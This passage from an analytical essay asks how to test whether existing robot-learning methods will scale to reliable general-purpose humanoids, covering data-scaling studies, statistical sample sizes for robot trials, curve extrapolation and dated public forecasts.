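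4. The outsiders run the robots without knowing which version they are testing, and publish every attempt and intervention.

AgiBot came fairly close with *GE-Act 2.0*. It trained four versions with the same recipe on datasets of different sizes, and its main robot's success rate rose at every step, from 17.1 per cent with 300 hours of data to 27.3 with 5,000 and 44.1 with 30,000. But AgiBot chose the 100 tasks itself and did not use the same amount of computation for each version. All four versions, including the 300-hour one, also started from components already trained on more than 30,000 hours of recordings.

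If a test fixes the details of a method too rigidly, it can suggest a limit that the method doesn't have. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. He first adjusted only 0.07 per cent of the parameters of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, and the arm succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, with no improvement as he added demonstrations. When he trained the whole part of the network that produces movements, the arm succeeded in 130 of 200. Another method, diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts because the arm hardly ever started moving. In the demonstrations, the operator stayed still for the first few seconds, and the policy had apparently learned to do the same. After Cowling cut those seconds, it succeeded in 49 of 150.

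A similar problem affects language models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible scaling law in small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but a clear one when they tried 256. A fair test should therefore keep the procedure for finding good settings fixed and let the settings change with scale.

Even then, it would test only one recipe. Under the sufficiency view, engineers can combine published methods, so a broader test would let them use anything published before a cut-off date. Jang wrote in March 2024 that all the pieces were already in the literature, which makes that month a natural cut-off for testing his claim. Someone would have to judge whether each later adjustment was ordinary engineering or a new idea, and people would probably disagree about some of them.

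### Why ordinary progress can't settle it

Companies rarely change one thing at a time, because they are trying to build a better robot, not to test which view is right. Generalist's GEN-1, for example, combined more data, new training methods and more computing power.

Retraining old methods on new data would help separate the causes of progress. Researchers could train a 2023 method and a 2026 method separately on each year's data, then run all four policies on the same robot. If the old method does nearly as well as the new one on the new data, most of the progress came from data. If the old method barely improves, the newer ideas were necessary. They could repeat the comparison on an older robot to measure how much the hardware contributed.

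Cowling compared ACT, a 2023 method that he trained without any earlier robot data, with the much newer π0.5 on a task in which one arm moves one ball. After 12 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16 of 40. After 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 and π0.5 in 30. The newer model did better with few demonstrations, but the older method overtook it when both had more. This mildly supports the sufficiency view, though the task is far from general work.

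π0.5 stayed near 70 per cent from 25 demonstrations onwards, which looks like a ceiling. It might not be one, because Cowling used the same number of training steps for every dataset. A policy with 200 demonstrations therefore saw each moment about 17 times less often than a policy with 12. He says the study can't tell a ceiling from too little training.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

Consider two invented robots that both fail in 40 per cent of attempts. Both improve with data at an exponent of 0.5, but one has a floor of 3 per cent that more data can't remove. To compare them, testers need enough attempts to be sure that a difference isn't luck. The usual formula for the number of attempts with each robot is

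n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

| Data | No floor | 3% floor | Attempts needed with each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 40% | 40% | No difference to find |
| 10 times | 12.6% | 14.7% | About 4,400 |
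| 100 times | 4.0% | 6.7% | About 1,100 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3% | 4.2% | About 490 |

With ten times the data, the rates are so close that testers need 8,800 attempts in total to tell them apart. At three minutes per attempt, including the time to reset the objects, testing takes 440 hours. With a thousand times the data, the difference is much easier to see, but someone has to pay for all that data first.

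The real problem is harder because nobody knows the exponent in advance and there is only one robot to measure. A failure rate of 14.7 per cent after a tenfold increase in data could come from a 3 per cent floor, or from no floor and a slightly lower exponent of 0.43. With a hundred times the original data, the robot would fail 6.7 per cent of the time with the floor and 5.4 per cent without it. Telling those rates apart takes about 5,300 attempts at each.

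More varied data can also end a real plateau. Ma and colleagues tested robots in simulated scenes with changed lighting, clutter and backgrounds. The success rate rose to 71.0 per cent with 8,475 hours of robot recordings, but was 70.8 per cent with 14,618 hours. Adding 45,938 hours of video of people raised it to 74.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the scenes where operators had recorded the robots. Someone who only added more of the same kind of recording might have mistaken the plateau for the limit of the method.

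Proving high reliability takes many attempts, even without a comparison. If a robot succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. A claim of 99.9 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence therefore requires about 3,000 attempts without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. By the same calculation, the 200 successes in a row that Generalist reported for servicing a vacuum cleaner support a success rate of at least 98.5 per cent.

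### How small real robot tests are

Most robot tests are far too small to tell the two views apart. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 well-known robot papers from 2023 to 2025. They typically made 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that only 70 stated how many real attempts their main result was based on.

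A success rate of 50 per cent measured over ten attempts is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction, according to *RoboLab* (2026). Over a hundred attempts, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from 70 per cent takes about 356 attempts with each policy. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten starting positions, the number of successes differed by two on average.

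Repeating one test thousands of times isn't enough either, because a robot can do well in an easy kitchen and badly in the next. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives a minimum number of different set-ups for each robot:

K ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

K is the number of set-ups, σ is how much the robot's true success rate varies between them, and δ is the difference the testers want to detect. If σ is 20 percentage points and δ is 5, the testers need at least 250 set-ups for each robot, however often it tries each one. The 4,400 attempts in the earlier example would therefore have to cover many kitchens.

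Small changes to a test can also affect the results as much as the choice of model. Arkhangelskiy found that moving a camera and a box to different sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. His tests therefore switch between models at random in the same session, and the operator doesn't know which one is running.

### Getting more from each attempt

One way researchers are trying to learn more from fewer attempts is to check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* reports that this reduces the number of attempts by up to 32 per cent without making the conclusions less reliable. Small differences still take many attempts to detect, though. In one close comparison in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), even an ideal version of this method had only about a 50 per cent chance of finding the difference after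 200 attempts with each policy, and needed 500 for an 80 per cent chance.

Testers can also record more than success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends early stopping to more detailed scores, such as credit for partial progress. Arkhangelskiy measures how long a robot takes to move each object. These times distinguished the models in two of three closely matched pairs, with at most 30 test runs per object. By contrast, he calculates that detecting a 5-point difference in success rates takes 600 to 1,500 paired runs.

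This works well for choosing between two models, but it is less useful for finding a limit on performance, because two robots can differ in speed and still have the same minimum failure rate. The choice of measure can also change which model wins. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, ACT came third among the robots on average time per object but first on how often it beat a person's time. Testers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

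Simulated attempts are much cheaper than real ones, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated attempts with a few real ones to estimate how well a policy does in reality. But a simulator can't produce a failure whose cause nobody has modelled, such as a loose cable. When a robot fails only a few times in a thousand attempts, many of those failures are likely to have such causes, so claims of very high reliability will still need to be tested on real robots.

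### Curves that bend

Researchers can also save money by measuring small systems and extending the curve, but the error grows the further they extend it. If they know the exponent only to within 0.05, their forecast of the failure rate could be off by about 12 per cent after a tenfold increase in data and about 40 per cent after a thousandfold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that having to estimate the floor as well makes the forecast even less certain.

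A good short-range forecast also does not show that the formula is right about the floor. Ignatov compared the standard formula with an alternative on about 2,000 predictions of measurements that neither had been fitted to. Their median errors were 2.60 and 2.57 per cent, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer either.

Some curves also have shapes that a simple power law can't describe. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that error often stays flat at first and follows a power law only later, and that in some systems it rises before falling again.

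A power law fitted to AgiBot's failure rates at 300 and 5,000 hours of data predicts 33 per cent success at 30,000 hours, but the robot reached 44 per cent. It never succeeded at straightening objects with up to 5,000 hours of data, then succeeded 30 per cent of the time with 30,000. A forecaster who saw only the first three results for that skill would have had good reason to suspect a stall.

A safer practice is to fit a formula without the largest systems, then check how well it predicts their performance. *RoboJEPA* (2026) did this with networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. It fitted several formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on models with 4 and 8 billion. However, the formulas forecast how accurately the networks predicted those results, and we would learn more about humanoids by repeating the exercise with success at real tasks.

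### Predictions with dates

Public forecasts offer a rougher test. Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year. In January 2026 he predicted that usable robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects that walking humanoids will still be too unsafe to work close to people without new kinds of mechanical systems.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
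|---|---|---|
| Jang | The first two or three general-purpose home robots go on sale | October 2027 |
| Gajewski | A robot can assemble its own siblings | About late 2028 |
| Brooks | An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 |
| Brooks | An affordable one | No earlier than 2035 |
| Brooks | Robot dexterity still "pathetic" beside human hands | Beyond 2036 |

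In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared two more of his robot forecasts correct about 18 months early. He had predicted in 2018 that, before 2028, no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He has seen no convincing demonstration of either. He also thinks his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots may be too optimistic, because nobody has shown one coping with the stairs, clutter and narrow gaps of ordinary homes.

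These forecasts are harder to prove wrong than they look. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a date is wrong only if it happens sooner. If the robot is late, the forecast doesn't identify the cause, which might be missing ideas, missing data or expensive motors. Brooks's forecast about dexterity has no agreed threshold, and he allows that hands could improve markedly and still be pathetic. Hindustan Times reported in late 2026 that the best robot hands already match or surpass human dexterity. Both sides could claim to be right in 2036 unless they agree on a test now, such as finding a key by touch in a full bag.

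At the other extreme, Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argued in the same article that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. He reasoned that AI can already plan long tasks, so a robot will be able to do them as soon as it can perform each dexterous action reliably. To score this prediction, someone must specify which parts the robot starts with and how much help it may have, because a robot that bolts on a finished arm has done much less than one that wires the motors.

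Questions on forecasting websites need equally careful wording. A long-running Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive requires, as its robotics condition, that the system can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. A single demonstration would satisfy that condition. A question about capable humanoids should instead specify how many unfamiliar homes the robot must work in, how many interventions per hour are allowed, and who chooses the chores.

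### Results that would count against each view

The sufficiency view would face strong evidence against it if a fixed set of methods levelled off at a failure rate too high for useful work. To be convincing, the plateau should last through at least two tenfold increases in varied data, and larger networks and better settings should not reduce the failure rate. People should also be able to do the same tasks by teleoperating the same robots, since otherwise the robots' hands may be causing the failures. Several laboratories should get the same result.

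If the exponent stayed near 0.1 on unfamiliar tasks, even at higher success rates, builders would run out of money long before the robot was reliable. That would count against the sufficiency view almost as strongly as a plateau.

The stall view would look doubtful if robots using methods from before the cut-off date became reliable at tasks chosen by outsiders, at a price customers would pay. Less frequent human intervention would also count against it, provided the robots were taking on new kinds of work. A thousand humanoids moving crates would be weak evidence, because one narrow job doesn't test whether skills transfer to other tasks.

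A new training method would count against both views if it quickly got below the failure rate at which every older method had levelled off, using the same recordings and robot. This would show that the older methods had fallen short but that progress had not stalled.
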